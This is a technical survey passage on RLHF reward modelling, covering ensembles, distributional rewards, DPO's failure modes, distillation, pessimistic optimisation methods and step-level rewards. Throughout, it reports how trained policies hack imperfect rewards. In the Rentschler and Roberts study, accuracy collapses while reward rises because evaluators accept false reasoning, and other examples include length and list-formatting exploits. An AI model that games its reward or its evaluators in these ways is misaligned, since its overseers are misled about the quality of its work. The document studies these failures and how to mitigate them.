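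### More varied ensembles, 2024–2026

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem in a formula. If each of J models has errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J].

If the errors of five reward models each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has variance 0.6σ². Adding more models with the same correlation cannot reduce this below 0.5σ². By contrast, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models brings the trained policy's reward towards the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. At that rate, four times as many models would halve the gap, but only if their errors average out.

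Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all the models rate a response at 1.5, its true quality could be 1.5, or −1 with a shared error of 2.5. Developers need outside evidence, such as human ratings or checkable answers, to distinguish these cases.

In their test on school maths problems, a weak language model wrote 32 answers to each problem and five reward models scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Ensembles of five beat single models by about 2.8 percentage points, and no other way of combining the scores clearly beat averaging.

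Reward models built on different base models might share fewer errors. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, using the same comparisons and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The difference largely disappeared only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model. Both results support the finding that pretraining is an important source of variety among reward models.

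Different base models can still learn the same mistakes when trained on the same comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined a dataset used to train four reward models and found imbalances that could lead all four to rely on the same superficial features.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on school maths, using four evaluators from different model families. The reward was the average log-probability the evaluators gave to an answer being correct. One evaluator was the model in training, and the other three were fixed. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had with one evaluator. The model had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. In runs with a single evaluator, showing the evaluator the correct answer to 1%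 of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on one shared network performed about as well as three full reward models. But that experiment used a synthetic gold model, and sharing almost the whole network removes the variety that comes from pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which ensembles with small trainable adapters resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate scoring layers.

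### Reward models that predict a distribution

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single score. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) does this by estimating quantiles, so that training can give more weight to the low end of the range. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles are too computationally demanding when large models learn from newly generated responses, and combines quantiles with conformal calibration instead. It thus applies the conformal methods behind much of Fisch's earlier work to policy training, where their usual assumption of exchangeability is hard to satisfy.

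Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from such a distribution:

−β × log(average of e^(−reward/β)).

The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. For the scores 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the formula gives −0.32 at β = 10, −0.78 at β = 1 and −0.98 at β = 0.1. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is Coste and colleagues' variance rule with a weight of 1/(2β). These five scores are far from normal, and the simplified version gives about −1.5 at β = 1, lower than any of them.

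Estimating the variance from so few models is also unreliable. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% of the true variance for an ensemble of five. And the formula barely lowers the score when the predicted distribution is narrow around a wrong value.

*RewardUQ* compared ensembles with Bayesian methods that estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. No method was consistently best, and results depended most on the base model's size and whether it had already been tuned as a reward model. The tests used existing comparisons and did not involve training policies, so they do not show which method best resists reward hacking.

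## Reward model distillation, pessimism and step-level rewards, 2024–2025

Ensembles are meant to make a reward model's scores more reliable. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It is simpler than RLHF, and large projects such as Llama 3 adopted it. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model is still worth having, because developers can use it to keep the policy from becoming extreme on the basis of little evidence.

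### How DPO can go wrong

Under the RLHF objective, the best policy scales the reference probabilities by e^(reward/β). DPO reverses this formula to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

implicit reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry model then gives the loss

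−log(1 / (1 + e^−gap)), where gap = implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B.

DPO adjusts the policy to reduce this loss over a fixed set of comparisons.

The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10. If ten people had judged the pair and seven had chosen A, the best gap would be 0.85, which predicts a 70% preference. But most datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the best fit is complete certainty. That requires an infinite gap, which the policy reaches by never producing B. A higher β can slow this down, but the loss is still lowest at an infinite gap.

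The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives A and B equally often. A policy that gives A 99% of the time and B 1% has a loss of 0.01. Another policy gives A once in 10,000 responses, B once in a billion, and something else almost every time. Its loss is 0.00001, so it is better by DPO's measure, although it almost never gives the preferred answer.

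Fisch and colleagues prove that such policies can be optimal when no response appears in more than one comparison and each response has its own adjustable parameter. Real language models share parameters between responses, so the proof doesn't establish that training them will produce such policies. The paper does give some evidence that training moves in this direction. It cites experiments in which preferred responses became less likely during DPO training, and it analyzes a toy model that ignores word order. Training the toy model on one pair steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability and shifts probability towards strings that repeat the token that best separates the two responses.

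### Matching a reward gap

Distillation gives the gap a finite target. Developers first train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy to minimize

(reward of A − reward of B − implicit reward gap)².

With β = 1, a reward gap of 2 and equal reference probabilities, the policy should produce A about 7.4 times as often as B, because e² ≈ 7.4. If it produces A 100 times as often, the implicit gap is 4.6 and the loss is 6.8, so training lowers the ratio.

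This stage needs no human labels, so developers can use as many response pairs as they like. They can compute all the rewards in advance, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. Two other groups independently proposed the same squared loss.

The gap is finite only because the reward model's scores are finite. The reward model usually learns from the same single judgments as DPO, with the same kind of loss, so its scores could also become far apart. A reward gap of 20 would give a target ratio of about 485 million to 1. Fisch and colleagues argue that explicit reward models are easier to regularize, and cite findings that these models generalize better than DPO's implicit rewards.

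Distillation does not solve the second problem by itself, because its loss also fixes only ratios. A policy could meet the 7.4-to-1 target by producing A 88% of the time and B 12%, or by producing A 0.0088% of the time and B 0.0012%. The paper proves that distillation finds the best policy under the RLHF objective, but only if the training pairs cover every possible pair of responses, which no real dataset comes close to doing.

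### Pessimism over several reward models

A policy that exactly matches a bad reward model is still bad, so Fisch and colleagues consider a set of plausible reward models and look for the policy with the best worst-case result. For each reward model, they score the policy by taking its average reward and subtracting the reference policy's average reward and the usual KL penalty. They then judge the policy by its lowest score. Subtracting the reference policy's reward cancels differences between the reward models' zero points.

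A small set of reward models may not contain a good one, but if the set is very large, almost any change from the reference policy will score badly under at least one model, so the trained policy will stay close to the reference.

In practice, the method minimizes

smallest distillation loss for any reward model in the set + γ × KL(reference ‖ policy).

The first term pushes the policy to match at least one of the reward models. The second, weighted by γ, favours matches that stay close to the reference policy. It is the "forward" KL divergence, which takes the two policies in the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty and grows without limit as the policy stops giving responses that the reference policy gives. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers 50% of the time each, and the new policy gives one of them 99.99% of the time. The usual KL divergence is 0.69, and would still be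 about 0.69 if the other answer disappeared. The forward divergence is already 3.9, and would become infinite. The forward divergence also discourages the policy from moving most of its probability to responses outside the data.

The same term can be added to DPO without distillation. The result, pessimistic DPO, keeps the reward gap finite.

### A test with biased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested the methods on comparisons with a known bias. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel all the pairs. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of them. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set. The oracle also judged the trained policies. Sets that favoured short summaries were the hardest, because their bias was the opposite of the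 oracle's.

When the longer summary won no more than half the time, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for the same fixed gap on every pair. Distillation from an ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO, which does not use distillation, did no better than the distillation methods, so matching the reward model seems to matter more than the forward KL term.

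The researchers built the ensemble around the bias they were testing. They trained its five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. When the full training set favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models with the opposite bias. Someone who did not know about the bias could not have built this ensemble, and one made from different checkpoints of a single training run gave no gain. The experiment therefore supports distillation as a defence against known biases, but provides little evidence about unknown ones. As in Coste and colleagues' experiment, the same model supplied the labels and judged the results.

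Without an added bias, the gains were small. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble version beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. When the two were compared directly, the ensemble version won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO, at 48.2% each.

### Does the theory hold?

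In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) object that pessimistic methods of this kind either depart from their theory when applied to language models or rely on unrealistic assumptions. They specifically criticize DPO with an added term that keeps the reference policy's responses likely. That description fits pessimistic DPO but not the squared distillation loss.

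The objection is that a pessimist should look for the policy with the best worst case, whereas the practical method first finds the least favourable reward model and then returns the best policy for that model. The two approaches agree if the set of reward models is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, but sets of neural networks generally are not.

Huang and colleagues give an example with one common answer, which has a reward of 0.5, and two rare ones. One reward model assigns the rare answers rewards of 1 and 0, and the other assigns them 0 and 1. If the data include neither rare answer, both models fit equally well. The cautious choice is the common answer, but the practical method has to pick one of the models and may favour an answer whose true reward is 0. A higher β reduces this risk but makes the policy worse in other ways.

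The objection also applies to a theorem in the distillation paper, which states that the best pessimistic policy is the one closest to the reference policy, by forward KL, among those that are optimal for some reward model in the set. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B 50% of the time each. One reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, and the other scores B 2 points higher than A. Any move away from 50% does worse under one of the models, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference policy. But the theorem's only candidates are the two policies that are each optimal for one model, and at β = 1 each of these gives its model's higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. The theorem therefore fails for some finite sets. Adding the average of the two reward models to the set would fix this example, because the average scores A and B equally and the reference policy is optimal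 for it.

The experimental gains do not depend on the theorem, but they are not evidence that optimizing for the worst case works. Huang and colleagues did not test the squared distillation loss, which did well in those experiments.

Their own method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO's loss with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. This penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above everything else. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the usual KL penalty gives this response about 2% of the time. The best policy under χPO's penalty gives it about nine times in a million.

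When Huang and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries with a standard β of 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons after one pass through the data, and DPO won 55.8%. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With β at 0.005, DPO fell to 0.5% after four passes, while χPO stayed at 51.6%. χPO therefore helps mainly when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak.

### Pessimism with a preference model

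A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Unlike a reward model, it can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Training then becomes a game in which the policy tries to produce responses that beat an opponent's. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that pessimism can backfire in this game.

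Suppose there are three possible responses. The data show that the first always beats the second, but contain no comparisons with the third. A policy that always gives the first response could lose every time, because the opponent might always give the third and the third might always beat the first. Always giving the third is no safer, since it might always lose to the first. The best guarantee comes from giving the first and third responses half the time each, which wins at least 25% of the time (counting a tie as half a win). So half the time, the cautious policy gives a response that nobody has evaluated. Pessimism about rewards prevents this by giving unseen responses low scores, so the policy avoids them.

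Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover well. The best policy in the example is then always to give the first response. They also prove that, in general, people will prefer the resulting policy to any well-covered alternative with a probability of at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε).

Here ε bounds how much the plausible preference models disagree about responses like those in the data, and C (at least 1) sets how far the alternatives may differ from the data. The bound is loose, guaranteeing only 30% even with C = 1 and ε = 0.01.

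Their algorithm, P3O, alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy against an average of its own recent versions. The second changes the preference model to make the policy less likely to win, with a penalty for departing from the original model on familiar responses. If the policy has been winning with a style that the data cover poorly, this second update can lower the preference for that style with little penalty. PRPO does the same with a reward model.

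The table shows how often each method's best version beat three methods without pessimism, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Flash. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Nash-EMA also trains against a preference model. In the last column, the judge was told to look for helpful answers that were not too long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness | Helpfulness and brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
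| P3O against DPO | 65% | 69% | 60% |
| P3O against REINFORCE | 63% | 54% | 60% |
| P3O against Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% | 59% |
| PRPO against DPO | 60% | 62% | 59% |
| PRPO against REINFORCE | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| PRPO against Nash-EMA | 58% | 24% | 58% |

The helpfulness results depend heavily on how the judge treats length. REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced answers 40% to 50% longer than those of the pessimistic methods. REINFORCE also formatted nearly all its answers as lists, one of the hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles had not eliminated. P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the style of the training data, with almost no KL penalty. The summary results are harder to interpret because the judge was told to prefer "very short" summaries, which favours methods that avoid length hacking.

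The language-model experiments also left out the restriction on the opponent. Gupta and colleagues considered it unnecessary there because the reference policy was similar to the source of the data, so they tested it only in small simulations with three responses. The restriction worked well when the rarely sampled response was bad, but methods without pessimism could do better when that response was good.

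They also tested the earlier pessimistic DPO. After full training, it beat plain DPO in 55% of comparisons on summaries but only 45% on helpfulness, which again suggests that the forward KL term does little by itself.

### Other ways to measure uncertainty

Pessimistic methods differ mainly in how they identify unreliable rewards. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show that staying close to the reference policy is not enough. In their example, a single misleading comparison involving a poor, rarely sampled response can spoil the policy. They prove that this can happen with a probability of at least about 10% for DPO, IPO and some settings of χPO. The result is consistent with χPO's guarantee, which assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, but developers often use comparisons of other models' responses.

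Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, keeps the worst-case approach to rewards but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. It also adjusts preference labels during training so that unreliable comparisons have less influence. They report gains over DPO of up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chat models. Like the distillation paper, they need conditions on the set of reward models to turn the worst-case problem into a simple loss.

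*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) goes further and drops the KL penalty. It fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, then trains the policy on its scores alone. The resulting policy moved far from the reference policy but still performed well, which suggests that a KL penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking can also rule out good policies. χPO takes the opposite approach and makes the penalty stricter. Which is better probably depends on whether the reward model can identify the responses it is likely to misjudge.

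In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of policies instead of reward models, training each policy on a separate part of the data and favouring responses on which the policies agree. This can reveal conclusions that depend on a few unusual comparisons. But if the whole dataset favours long answers, a random split will leave the same bias in every part. The ensemble in the distillation experiment avoided this only because its designers chose the subsets by length.

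### Rewarding progress in reasoning

All these methods score a complete response. For a long mathematical solution, a single score does not show which steps helped. Process reward models score each step, and *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which Fisch co-wrote, is about what that score should measure.

In the paper, a step's reward is the change it makes in the chance of eventually reaching a correct solution. If a model continuing from the current point succeeds 30% of the time, and after one more step it succeeds 50% of the time, the reward for that step is 0.2. A step that only restates the problem leaves the chance unchanged and gets no reward, even if it is true and well written.

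The model used to estimate these chances, called the prover, should be different from the one being improved, and its success should depend on the step taken. A model that almost never solves the problem would have a chance near zero before and after most steps, so its own success rate would give little information about those steps. A prover that can recover from any mistake would be equally uninformative, because its chance of success would always be high.

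Estimating the chances directly would require many attempts from every step, so the researchers trained verifiers to predict progress. Searches guided by these verifiers were more than 8% more accurate than searches guided by reward models that scored only the final result, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Correct answers are a more reliable basis for these rewards than human preferences, but a search can still exploit errors in the verifiers' predictions.
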